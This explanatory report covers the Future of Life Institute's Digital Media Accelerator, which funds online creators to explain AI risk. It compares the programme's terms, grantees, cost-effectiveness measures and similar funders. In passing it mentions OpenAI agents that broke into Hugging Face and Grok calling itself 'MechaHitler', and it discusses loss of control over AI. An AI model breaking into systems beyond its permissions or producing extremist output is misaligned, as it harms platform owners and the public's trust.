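# The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator: paying creators to explain AI risk

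## What is the Digital Media Accelerator, and why does FLI fund creators?

The Digital Media Accelerator is a programme that pays creators to make content about the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, opened it in March 2025. A creator here is a person or small team who publishes to their own audience, for example on YouTube or TikTok, or through a podcast or newsletter.

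Funders usually pay creators through a grant, which supports the creator's own project or channel, or a sponsorship, which pays for one video, episode or segment that carries the funder's subject or message. For example, ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science channel SciShow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. FLI speaks only of "support" and funding, but most of what it offers through the accelerator looks like grant funding.

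### The Future of Life Institute

FLI was founded in 2014. Volunteers ran it at first, coordinated by co-founder Victoria Krakovna, according to FLI's *About us*. It now has offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London, and says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its mission is to "advocate for a human future". In practice, it lobbies for AI regulation, makes grants and tries to win over the public.

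Elon Musk gave the seed money for FLI's first grants to academic AI safety researchers. FLI now draws on an endowment from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it accepts no money from governments or AI companies, including Musk's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to FLI's *Finances*. Of that, $26.7 million went to grants to charitable organisations and $5.8 million to media and outreach. These figures don't list the accelerator separately, so its share is unknown.

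In 2023 FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI labs to temporarily halt their largest projects. FLI's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatories, but the labs did not pause. FLI has kept writing open letters since, but it has also put more effort into reaching people who don't read them.

### Launch

FLI almost certainly launched the accelerator in March 2025. Its newsletter of 5 March, *Meet PERCEY*, does not mention the programme. In the next edition, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, which FLI's newsletter archive dates to 31 March, FLI told readers that it had "just launched" the programme and invited them to apply. The Washington Post also puts the launch in 2025.

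The accelerator followed earlier FLI efforts to pay for public outreach. In 2024 FLI ran Superintelligence Imagined, a contest for creative work about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. A few weeks before the accelerator opened, FLI's January newsletter, *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (2025), made a last call for a much larger programme, Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI. That programme offered up to $5 million, probably in awards of $100,000 to $500,000, for teaching particular groups about AI or organising at the grassroots. The accelerator was separate from both. It was for people who publish online, and it had no closing date.

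### The case for paying creators

FLI makes its case at the top of the accelerator's page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, in text that has not changed since at least 23 April 2025. FLI first argues that companies are racing "recklessly" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and have no way to control it. The underlying fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. At its most extreme, this is a fear of existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future.

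FLI then writes that top experts agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The phrase comes from a one-sentence statement that another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published in 2023 and that several heads of AI companies signed. As an alternative, FLI proposes what it calls Tool AI, meaning controllable systems that assist people rather than replace them. FLI says the world can still choose that path if it acts soon, but that the public knows too little about what is happening. It therefore wants creators who can explain AGI, control problems, misaligned goals (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and the concentration of power in Big Tech in terms their own audiences will recognise.

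The premise about danger is the most contested part of FLI's argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. This conflicts with FLI's argument less than it seems to, since a researcher can think a catastrophe is distant or unlikely and still want governments to treat it as a priority. But FLI's page doesn't mention the disagreement.

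FLI's page gives no figures to support its premise of public ignorance, but a finding from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, fits the claim. It found that the public ranks existential risk last among its possible worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Yet when pollsters ask about superintelligence directly, people tend to side with FLI. In a March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely US voters, which appears alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 80% preferred strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. Campaigners published that poll, and the wording of such questions matters. Still, if both findings are roughly right, the public needs little persuading but mostly does not think about the subject. FLI could then gain more from videos that make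 the risk vivid than from videos that argue the case.

Creators can reach people whom FLI's own channels probably miss. FLI has run a podcast since 2015, and its newsletter had some 44,000 subscribers when FLI announced the accelerator, but those subscribers have presumably heard the message already. Two FLI short films about autonomous weapons have more than 75 million views between them, according to FLI's *Communications*, but a hit film does not give FLI a regular audience. A creator's followers come for something else and keep coming back. Other AI safety groups have reasoned in much the same way. For about a decade, the movement's wealthy donors had concentrated on elite institutions, and The Washington Post described the turn to social video as a change of strategy.

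### What FLI asks for

FLI says it is looking for creators who already have a following and are interested in raising awareness of AI risk, and for people with compelling ideas for content that would bring the subject to new audiences. It is "especially eager" to support those who would keep discussing AI safety as part of their regular output.

This does not make clear whether an applicant needs both an audience and an idea. *Digital Media Accelerator*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, requires only one of the two. By that listing, a newcomer with a compelling idea could apply. The movement tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good, and FLI says it has no affiliation with it. On its own page, FLI sets no minimum number of followers, gives no range for awards, and does not explain whether it looks at scripts before publication.

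The six examples of fundable content are more concrete:

- a series of YouTube explainers on AI safety topics
- a channel, for instance on TikTok, for daily AI news
- a newsletter that explains new AI safety research papers
- a short series on what advanced AGI would do to jobs, from an account that already has another focus, such as education
- more coverage of AI risk on an existing technology news channel
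- a podcast series for general listeners about progress towards AGI

Four of these six could be new ventures devoted to AI from the start. The education account and the technology channel would already have audiences who came for other reasons, and FLI would be paying to reach them. That makes the grant somewhat like a sponsorship, except that FLI leaves the creator to propose the content.

In April 2025, FLI accepted applications on a rolling basis through a form that it expected to take about 30 minutes. It warned that it could not give everyone detailed feedback because of the number of submissions. *Future of Life Institute Digital Media Accelerator 2026* (Ogar, 2026) still listed the rolling deadline on 20 July 2026.

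### How the terms have changed

By 2 December 2026, FLI had not changed its case or its six examples, but had made several additions. Applicants can now use a portal to look up earlier applications and any follow-ups. FLI also warns that reviews are taking longer than normal, but does not say why.

The addition that most affects the audience is a disclosure requirement. FLI now says all successful applicants must "disclose our support in a manner appropriate for their platform", but it doesn't specify where the notice should go or how prominent it should be. A podcaster might mention the funding aloud, while a video creator might use a label or a note in the description.

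FLI added the sentence stating this requirement between 23 April 2025, when the page did not have it, and 2 December 2026. In April 2026, the *Digital Media Accelerator* listing on Effective Altruism New Zealand's job board had a copy of FLI's text that continued past where the sentence now appears but did not include it. This is weak evidence that FLI added the requirement in mid or late 2026, because the listing is undated and whoever posted it may have copied the text a year earlier.

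Despite the gap, the first grantees may have been required to disclose FLI's funding. Funders often put disclosure requirements in the grant agreement, and FLI's agreements with its creators are not public.

The other change is a list of priorities headed "Update: September 2026". FLI now gives preference to content on three topics: the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn towards a more "pro-human" path; emerging risks, escalating harms and worrying incidents involving advanced AI; and the possibility of losing control of such systems, including what that could look like. The vocabulary, especially in the first, comes from FLI's wider campaigning.

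### The accelerator among FLI's campaigns

FLI lists the accelerator among its communications team's projects, alongside its contests, statements and advertising. The oldest of the current campaigns, *Keep the Future Human*, began at almost the same time as the accelerator. The newsletter that announced the accelerator also introduced the campaign's essay, written by Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's executive director and now its president and CEO. Aguirre defines AGI as the convergence of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues for closing "the gates" to it and building powerful Tool AI instead. In September 2025 FLI announced a contest with more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media based on the essay. Entrants had to engage with Aguirre's ideas and bring them to more people. The accelerator's terms are looser, since applicants do not have to mention any FLI text.

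The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as Futurism's *Steves Unite* reported. This goes well beyond the 2023 letter, which called for a pause. By 1 November, more than 65,000 people had signed the statement.

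FLI then launched a paid advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February 2026. It could spend up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. FLI's figure is a maximum, though outside coverage, such as Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, gave the sum simply as $8 million. At the $100,000 a month that FLI has said it plans to spend on creators through the accelerator, $8 million would last more than six years.

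The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed on 4 March. A coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations had settled the text in New Orleans in January, and FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the project. Its 33 principles include human control over AI, off-switches for powerful systems, legal liability for developers and the same conditional ban on superintelligence. The preamble describes two possible paths, a "race to replace" in which machines take over from people as creators, counsellors and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions, and an alternative in which controllable tools make people more capable. Aguirre also used the phrase "race to replace", with the hyphens that later appeared on the accelerator's page, in the launch press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

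On 15 September 2026 FLI brought more than 650 people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The main attraction, previewed in NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), was the pairing of Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, with Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House. According to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026), both called for stronger oversight of AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the following day.

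FLI revised the accelerator's priorities in that same month. The timing may be a coincidence, but the new priorities share the declaration's terms "race-to-replace" and "pro-human." FLI also uses "escalating harms" to describe the damage from present-day systems when it addresses whether it cares about present-day issues, and it treats those harms as an early stage on a path to uncontrollable superintelligence. Loss of control, the oldest of the three themes, was on the accelerator's page from the beginning, and the declaration's opening section is about keeping humans in charge.

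Some of this continues FLI's earlier message under a new slogan. In April 2025, FLI was already contrasting AI that empowers people with AI that replaces them. But a creator could come to any view on the original topics, such as control problems or the implications of AGI. A creator who accepts the first of the new priorities agrees to start from the premise that the industry is racing to replace people, and to look for a way out.

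These are still preferences. On the page, FLI does not ask applicants to endorse the declaration, and it still lists the older topics and examples. A creator who wanted to explain safety papers in a newsletter could apply in December 2026 just as in April 2025, but might wait longer for an answer because FLI now has a queue of applications and a list of favoured subjects.

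## Which creators has it funded, and what is known about the results?

Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Washington Post in April 2026 that the accelerator had funded 30 projects since its launch. FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on the program, according to its application form, as cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the article. That is $1.2 million a year, about a fifth of what FLI spent on media and outreach in 2025, though FLI may count the money under grants instead.

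Thirteen months at $100,000 a month would be $1.3 million, or roughly $43,000 for each of the 30 projects, but the true average could easily be half or double that. The $100,000 is a planned amount, and FLI has not said when it adopted the plan or whether it has spent that much. A "project" could be one video or a year of a podcast, and one creator could have had several. FLI may also have promised money that it had not yet paid.

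### Grantees

FLI does not publish a list of the accelerator's grantees, so their names have to come from creators and the people around them. FLI's *Grantmaking work* page lists grant programmes going back to 2015 and the grants made under them, but not the accelerator. FLI does name recipients of other media funding. In May 2026, for example, it published a recommended grant of $250,000 for the *AI Narrative Project*, which tries to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

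The best-documented grantee is Petr Lebedev, who runs the YouTube channel SciencePetr. His 2026 funding appeal, *AI safety YouTube channel*, is on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects. In it he reports receiving $35,000 from FLI "via the Digital Media Incubator". FLI has no known programme of that name, so he almost certainly means the accelerator.

Lebedev has a doctorate in physics and used to work at Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. He then made videos at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. SciencePetr had about 40,000 subscribers within a few months of launching. Lebedev makes explainers for people who may not know what a neural network is. His subjects have included Anthropic's Mythos model, "cognitive offloading" (letting a machine do your thinking) and the benchmarks that researchers use to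 track AI progress. He was also working on two videos with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

FLI's grant looks small next to Lebedev's other income. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gave him $120,000 for three videos promoting those courses, or $40,000 a video. That fee also paid for publicity, so it doesn't measure production costs. But Lebedev plans 12 to 18 videos a year and employs editors and animators, some of them nearly full-time, and $35,000 would cover little of that expense. He does not say what FLI's share paid for.

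Lebedev thinks the most likely failure is that his videos keep reaching existing subscribers without getting into YouTube's suggestions. That would be a problem for FLI too, since it wants new audiences. He disclosed the grant in his appeal to potential donors, but he doesn't say there what he tells his viewers about it.

Siliconversations, a YouTube channel of AI safety animations, has probably also received FLI money. In September 2025, a commenter on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, called the channel "FLI-funded" and credited it with about 2 million views on AI safety. The money may have come from the accelerator, which had been open for six months, but the commenter did not name it, and FLI also pays for videos in other ways. By 2026 the channel had 150,000 subscribers, according to *The quest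 to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), an account of the Frame Fellowship, a residency for creators. Some Frame fellows also later received FLI money.

One creator has said almost explicitly that they received an accelerator grant, one channel may have received one, and at least 28 funded projects have not been publicly identified.

Several other creators have worked with FLI, but the evidence below does not show that the accelerator funded them. In its notes to *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, the science podcast StarTalk thanked "our friends at Future of Life Institute" for supporting the episode. The notes disclose a sponsorship but do not mention the accelerator. FLI's newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* presented a video made with its "partners at Pindex", a YouTube channel, apparently before the accelerator existed. HITRECORD, which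 develops film and television projects, received money for digital content on AI safety, but FLI's *2025 Grants* page lists that among its institutional grants.

The Future of Life Institute's communications page features recent videos, such as *Why the job market is collapsing* from May 2026, under a heading that covers both the institute's own productions and collaborations with other creators. The page doesn't show which are which, or whether the accelerator paid for any of them.

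### Measuring what the money buys

FLI has not published an evaluation of the accelerator. It has released no view counts or watch times for the 30 projects, and no surveys of their audiences. The most detailed public attempt to price this kind of work comes from Manifund, where Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), the Manifund edition of the forum post, compared about ten channels. Abramovitch did most of the analysis. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

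quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The last three terms are ratings:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people with more influence or more resources count for more. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets an important point across. The benchmark is an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. If a rater would swap two minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
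- Qm is how far the message matches what the rater wants people to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

Dividing the total by cost gives a score per dollar. Abramovitch used a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that viewers watched a third of each video, unless creators sent him their own data. He counted creators' unpaid time as a cost, valued at roughly what they could have earned, and subtracted any revenue from advertising and sponsors.

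Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy about 8 ordinary viewer minutes through YouTube promotion, 10 by paying people the average global wage to watch, and 24 quality-adjusted minutes through a Super Bowl advertisement. These three estimates exclude the cost of making the video. The first two figures are also not adjusted for quality, so some of the gap between them and the good channels comes from the quality ratings.

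AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, were among the most cost-effective channels. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes were also among the most cost-effective. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth in cost-effectiveness. It had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

If a $35,000 grant covered the whole cost of a project, the project would need 5.25 million adjusted minutes to reach 150 per dollar. If the ratings multiplied out to 1 and people watched a third of a 20-minute video, that would take nearly 800,000 views. Lebedev has reached that many before with a video featuring the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but he made it for Palisade, an established organisation, and not for his new channel.

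### FLI's results on this measure

Neither SciencePetr nor Siliconversations was in the original ranking. The closest entry was FLI's own podcast, which the accelerator does not fund, and its figures were badly off. Abramovitch had listed 17 million views and a cost of $500,000. Michael Trazzi, a filmmaker and podcaster whose own channels were in the ranking, pointed out that 17 million was the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast itself had closer to 1 million. Abramovitch replied that he had used the whole channel's views, that FLI had not answered his request for data, and that this entry relied more on his own estimates than any other.

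The correction would move the podcast from near the top of another commenter's ranking to ninth out of ten. That commenter had re-ranked the channels by plain views per dollar, and the podcast had 35. With 1 million views and the same cost, it would have 2.

A third commenter applied the method to *Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. The 27-minute film had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes watching. The commenter divided this by a $20,000 grand prize and got about 228 viewer minutes per dollar.

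The prize came from FLI's Superintelligence Imagined contest, not from the accelerator. The amount is also uncertain. FLI advertised five prizes of $10,000 each, and at $10,000 the result doubles to 456. The bigger problem is that a prize rewards a finished film and need not match its cost. Trazzi believed that Shepherd had spent less than $20,000, but that the figure would be higher if it included her time, as Abramovitch's method requires.

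The 228 figure is also unadjusted, so it can't be compared with the 150 to 300 for good channels. Abramovitch's combined ratings ranged from 0.1 for Trazzi's TikTok clips to 12 for Miles's videos. Applying those two ratings to *Writing Doom* would give it a score of about 23 or 2,740 per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen later added the film to their results, but without quality ratings.

### Disputes over the ratings

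Abramovitch describes his weights as subjective and invites people to substitute their own. Trazzi did so for his YouTube channel and raised its combined rating from 0.2 to 2.7. Creators have an interest in how their own work scores, but Trazzi's point about consistency was fair, since Cognitive Revolution, which had a rating 12 times as high as his channel's, had cross-posted one of his interviews. Another commenter agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable but thought 0.1 might be about right for TikTok.

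They also argued about Miles's high audience rating. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi objected that people naturally thought of Miles because he had been almost the only person making AI safety videos for years. Abramovitch conceded that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, since he had met most of the people at one venue and a social event there, but he thought the rating should, if anything, be higher. He wanted to reach people who might become safety researchers.

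This limits how useful the ranking is for judging the accelerator. FLI wants to inform the general public, and a viewer who votes and talks to neighbours may matter as much to it as a computer science student. FLI could use the same formula with its own audience ratings and get a quite different order.

### Do minutes matter?

Other critics objected that the formula counts every minute equally, which favours long videos, although the first minute a person spends on AI risk is probably worth more than the hundredth. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but said he would prefer the hour-long video if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. He thought each extra minute was worth only slightly less, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute. Drew Spartz,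 who runs AI Species, supported him by pointing out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video.

Advertising prices suggest that short clips have less influence, but advertisers want sales, and a first encounter with an idea could matter without leading to a sale. When the commenter re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips moved to the top with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36.

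A deeper objection is that watching isn't the goal. One commenter compared measuring viewer minutes to counting bednets distributed when the aim is to prevent malaria. Another, who makes interactive training films, noted that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs, and suggested that the post was really about cost per view. Abramovitch largely agreed, saying that a funder is trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to government, and that viewer minutes were an imperfect proxy in a first attempt.

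Better measures exist. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mainly through traditional media, said the group had used surveys to measure how many people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its material. The average lasting change was 22%. The group had tried the same approach on some YouTube videos.

Viewers' actions are easier to count when a video asks for a specific one. Trazzi reported that a Siliconversations video urging viewers to email their representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. After talking to people at ControlAI, he said this was far more than the group had got from a collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations. He attributed the difference to Siliconversations making the request the entire point of the video. The emails were part of a ControlAI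 campaign, and nothing connects them to FLI's funding of the channel. The comparison does show that watch time can be a poor predictor of action, though counting emails would miss a viewer who changes career years later.

Two further criticisms of the ranking apply especially to a programme that funds new ventures. Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, complained that it puts young channels at a disadvantage, because they spend money early in the hope of an audience later. Abramovitch preferred to measure what had already happened, because every creator would argue that their own channel was about to grow. Another commenter said that ranking only established YouTubers leaves out the attempts that collapsed or never found viewers, which makes the overall effort look cheaper than it is. Some of the accelerator's 30 projects have presumably failed in these ways, but nobody outside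 FLI can count them without a list of grantees.

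## How does it compare with other funding for creators who cover AI?

Other funders have published more than the Accelerator about what their money paid for. They differ mostly in how much control they give creators. ControlAI sponsors individual videos that carry its message. Two residencies in the San Francisco Bay Area support creators for weeks at a time and let them choose most of what they make. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs its own channel. Political groups backed by people in the AI industry also pay creators, but to promote quite different views.

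### ControlAI's sponsorships

ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

This is the best public evidence for an idea behind the accelerator, that a message reaches many more people through a channel they already follow. It doesn't show whether those viewers were persuaded, and the newspaper gave no prices, so the cost per view is unknown. ControlAI's *Fighting to keep humanity in control* reports more than 150 million views on the group's AI risk content. Very few of those can have come from its own YouTube channel, and the total may include advertisements.

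ControlAI can be closely involved in what a partner makes. A writer from the animation channel Rational Animations worked with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, on the script for a joint video. ControlAI then gave several rounds of feedback, according to *RA x ControlAI video*, the channel's post about the project. The video ended by asking viewers to support ControlAI. One reader of the post liked the video but wished it had given general advice instead, because viewers who later distrusted ControlAI might also stop trusting the channel.

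ControlAI paid for an episode of SciShow, but it did not win over the host, Hank Green. He told The Washington Post that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone.

ControlAI's message is also narrower than FLI's. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the group's communications deal only with extinction risk from superintelligence, because a vague dislike of AI leads to weak policies. By that reasoning, a series about AGI and jobs would be a poor use of money, but FLI gives one as an example of what the accelerator might fund.

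Miotti and his colleagues think $50 million a year would give ControlAI roughly a 10% chance of securing a ban. Part of that budget would buy around 2 billion ad impressions, because they estimate that an average person must see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. If so, one sponsored episode does little by itself. The estimate also supports FLI's preference for creators who keep coming back to the subject.

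### The Frame Fellowship

Austin Chen, who co-wrote the viewer-minute ranking, and Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship to train creators. The idea came from seeing how cheaply people could make AI safety videos, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, and the fellowship was modelled on MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

The first cohort ran for eight weeks between January and March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. An advertisement for the programme, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources. But one accepted fellow asked for money on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs, so some fellows may have received less than the advertisement offered.

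Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, and could cover either workplace automation or catastrophe. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, mostly covers AI in relation to jobs.

By Frame's own count, the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views. That is about 24 pieces per fellow and 27,000 views per piece, though a few popular pieces could account for much of the total. ControlAI's two video collaborations got about half as many views in total.

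Frame also reports that 60% of its 11 fellows (six or seven people) went on to receive funding, contracts or partnerships from FLI, ControlAI, BlueDot, the Seismic Foundation and others. Frame does not break the figure down by funder, so it is unclear how many received FLI money or whether any of it came through the accelerator. But the two programmes complement each other, since a creator can spend two months learning the subject at Frame and then ask FLI to pay for a project.

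The second cohort, of 14 creators, was scheduled to run for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Its members included a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist and the founder of a media company with more than a million subscribers. Frame also added a track that places creators inside AI safety organisations to help spread the organisations' work. For example, one fellow was to work with the Center for AI Safety to turn research into content. The organisations probably have more influence over these creators' subject matter than anyone had over the first cohort's.

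### Plz Don't Kill Us and the Center for AI Safety

Frame's 60% rule looks strict compared with the terms of Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp held in Berkeley in July 2026. Nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free for the month. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave, but the video could be about anything that was not needlessly cruel or carelessly misinformed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-established groups working on existential risk from AI, paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* gives no total cost beyond a mentor's complaint that the event was a "multi-million-dollar thing".

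The organisers tried hard to convince fellows that they did not have to cover AI. They hoped that some would become interested anyway and get their audiences interested too. One organiser also wanted connections with successful creators whom the movement could call on later.

Most fellows did not go viral. One who did got more than 6 million views on TikTok by debunking misinformation about how much water data centres use, not by warning about AI. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, came closer to what the organisers wanted. During the bootcamp she posted about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

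The fellows had creative freedom, but their videos showed little disagreement about the risk itself. An organiser told Transformer that he would encourage fellows to argue against taking existential risk seriously if they felt that way. The reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. A funder can shape the message without editing scripts, by choosing whom to support and whom they spend time with. FLI also chooses whom to support, but its grantees do not have to live together.

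The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives on 8 October, all launched within about a week, to mobilise creators, the music industry and others. Singh had earlier run creator campaigns with the center and similar groups, and one campaign got more than 2.5 million views through five creators. After two months, it is too early to judge the new initiatives by their reach.

### AI in Context

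80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, started the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. It has published unusually full accounts for its first two long videos. The first dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates beyond human control, and the second covered Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
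|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | about 11 cents | about 40 cents |

The average shares are close to the third that Abramovitch assumed. The first video cost nearly four times the accelerator's rough average of $43,000 a project, so FLI is probably not funding many productions of this size. 80,000 Hours could also promote its video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, which a new channel cannot do.

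Short clips may not be much cheaper per hour watched. Before Frame began, Singh proposed on Manifund to spend $55,000 paying 100 creators for about 275 videos, or $200 a video. He projected 11 to 14 million views, at about $3.90 to $5 per 1,000. If every viewer watched for a full minute, each hour watched would cost 23 to 30 cents, which is between the figures for the two AI in Context videos. But these were projections, and many people swipe past a clip within seconds.

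80,000 Hours also estimated that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to advise and probably pay less attention, but they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the video. On this estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between about $0.33 and $33 with the first video, and between about $1.20 and $120 with the second.

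Even the low estimate compared well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. The team said its biggest open question was how much the videos changed what people do. FLI could apply a smaller discount, since it is not trying to steer viewers into new careers.

### Money from the AI industry

Creators can also earn money by promoting American AI. Much of the public information about this concerns Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They must report their donors, while political nonprofits generally do not have to, so critics call the nonprofits' spending "dark money".

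Leading the Future opposes AI regulation. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

In May 2026, WIRED published an investigation by Taylor Lorenz into Build American AI's influencer campaign. Lorenz got the story after receiving an offer to take part, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video to spread the message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. At that price, the accelerator's planned monthly budget would pay for 20 videos.

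Build American AI supplied sample lines, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Two lifestyle creators labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, according to excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a critic of the industry. OpenAI disputes being named in that title, saying that it has given no money or other support to either group and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity.

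A later investigation found signs of a larger market with even less disclosure. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI, most of them favourable to the industry. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, though one was marked as an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

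The evidence for payment is indirect and consists mainly of tracking links that Model Republic traced to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that declined to comment. Model Republic also has a side in this dispute, since it belongs to the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog that was due to host a fellow from Frame's second cohort. But it reported that three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, so hidden payment may not be limited to one side.

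It is not confined to AI either. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes paid political posting as an opaque, multimillion-dollar industry. It cites a California investigation into undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor. The regulator closed the case without fines.

The industry's financial advantage may also be shrinking. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote that AI safety PACs had become a major source of election money.

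### What is distinctive about the accelerator

| Funder or programme | What it pays for | Who chooses the content | Known money | Disclosure | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator | A creator's project or channel | The creator proposes, FLI selects | $100,000 a month planned | Grantees must disclose FLI's support | None published |
| ControlAI | Single videos | Varies; it co-wrote at least one script | Prices not known | Rule not known | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two videos |
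| Frame, first cohort | Training and living costs | The creator, with 60% on AI and society | Total not known | Rule not known | About 7 million views |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | A month's lodging | The creator | Total not known | Rule not known | Over 6 million views for one video |
| AI in Context | An in-house channel | 80,000 Hours | About $334,000 for two videos | 80,000 Hours publishes under its own name | 11.6 million views for two videos |
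| Build American AI | Single posts | The funder supplies messages | About $5,000 per TikTok video | Some ads did not name the funder | Not known |

The accelerator is the only one of these programmes that takes applications year-round from creators seeking funding for their own ideas. Applicants do not have to move to California or deliver a funder's script, although FLI's September 2026 priorities give them a reason to adopt its framing. FLI also publishes its disclosure requirement, so viewers and journalists can hold grantees to it.

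This flexibility makes the accelerator's results harder to measure. ControlAI can count the views on an episode it sponsored, but if FLI helps start a channel that gains an audience two years later, FLI has to decide how much of that audience to credit to the grant.

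## What are the objections to paying creators to warn about AI, and how are they answered?

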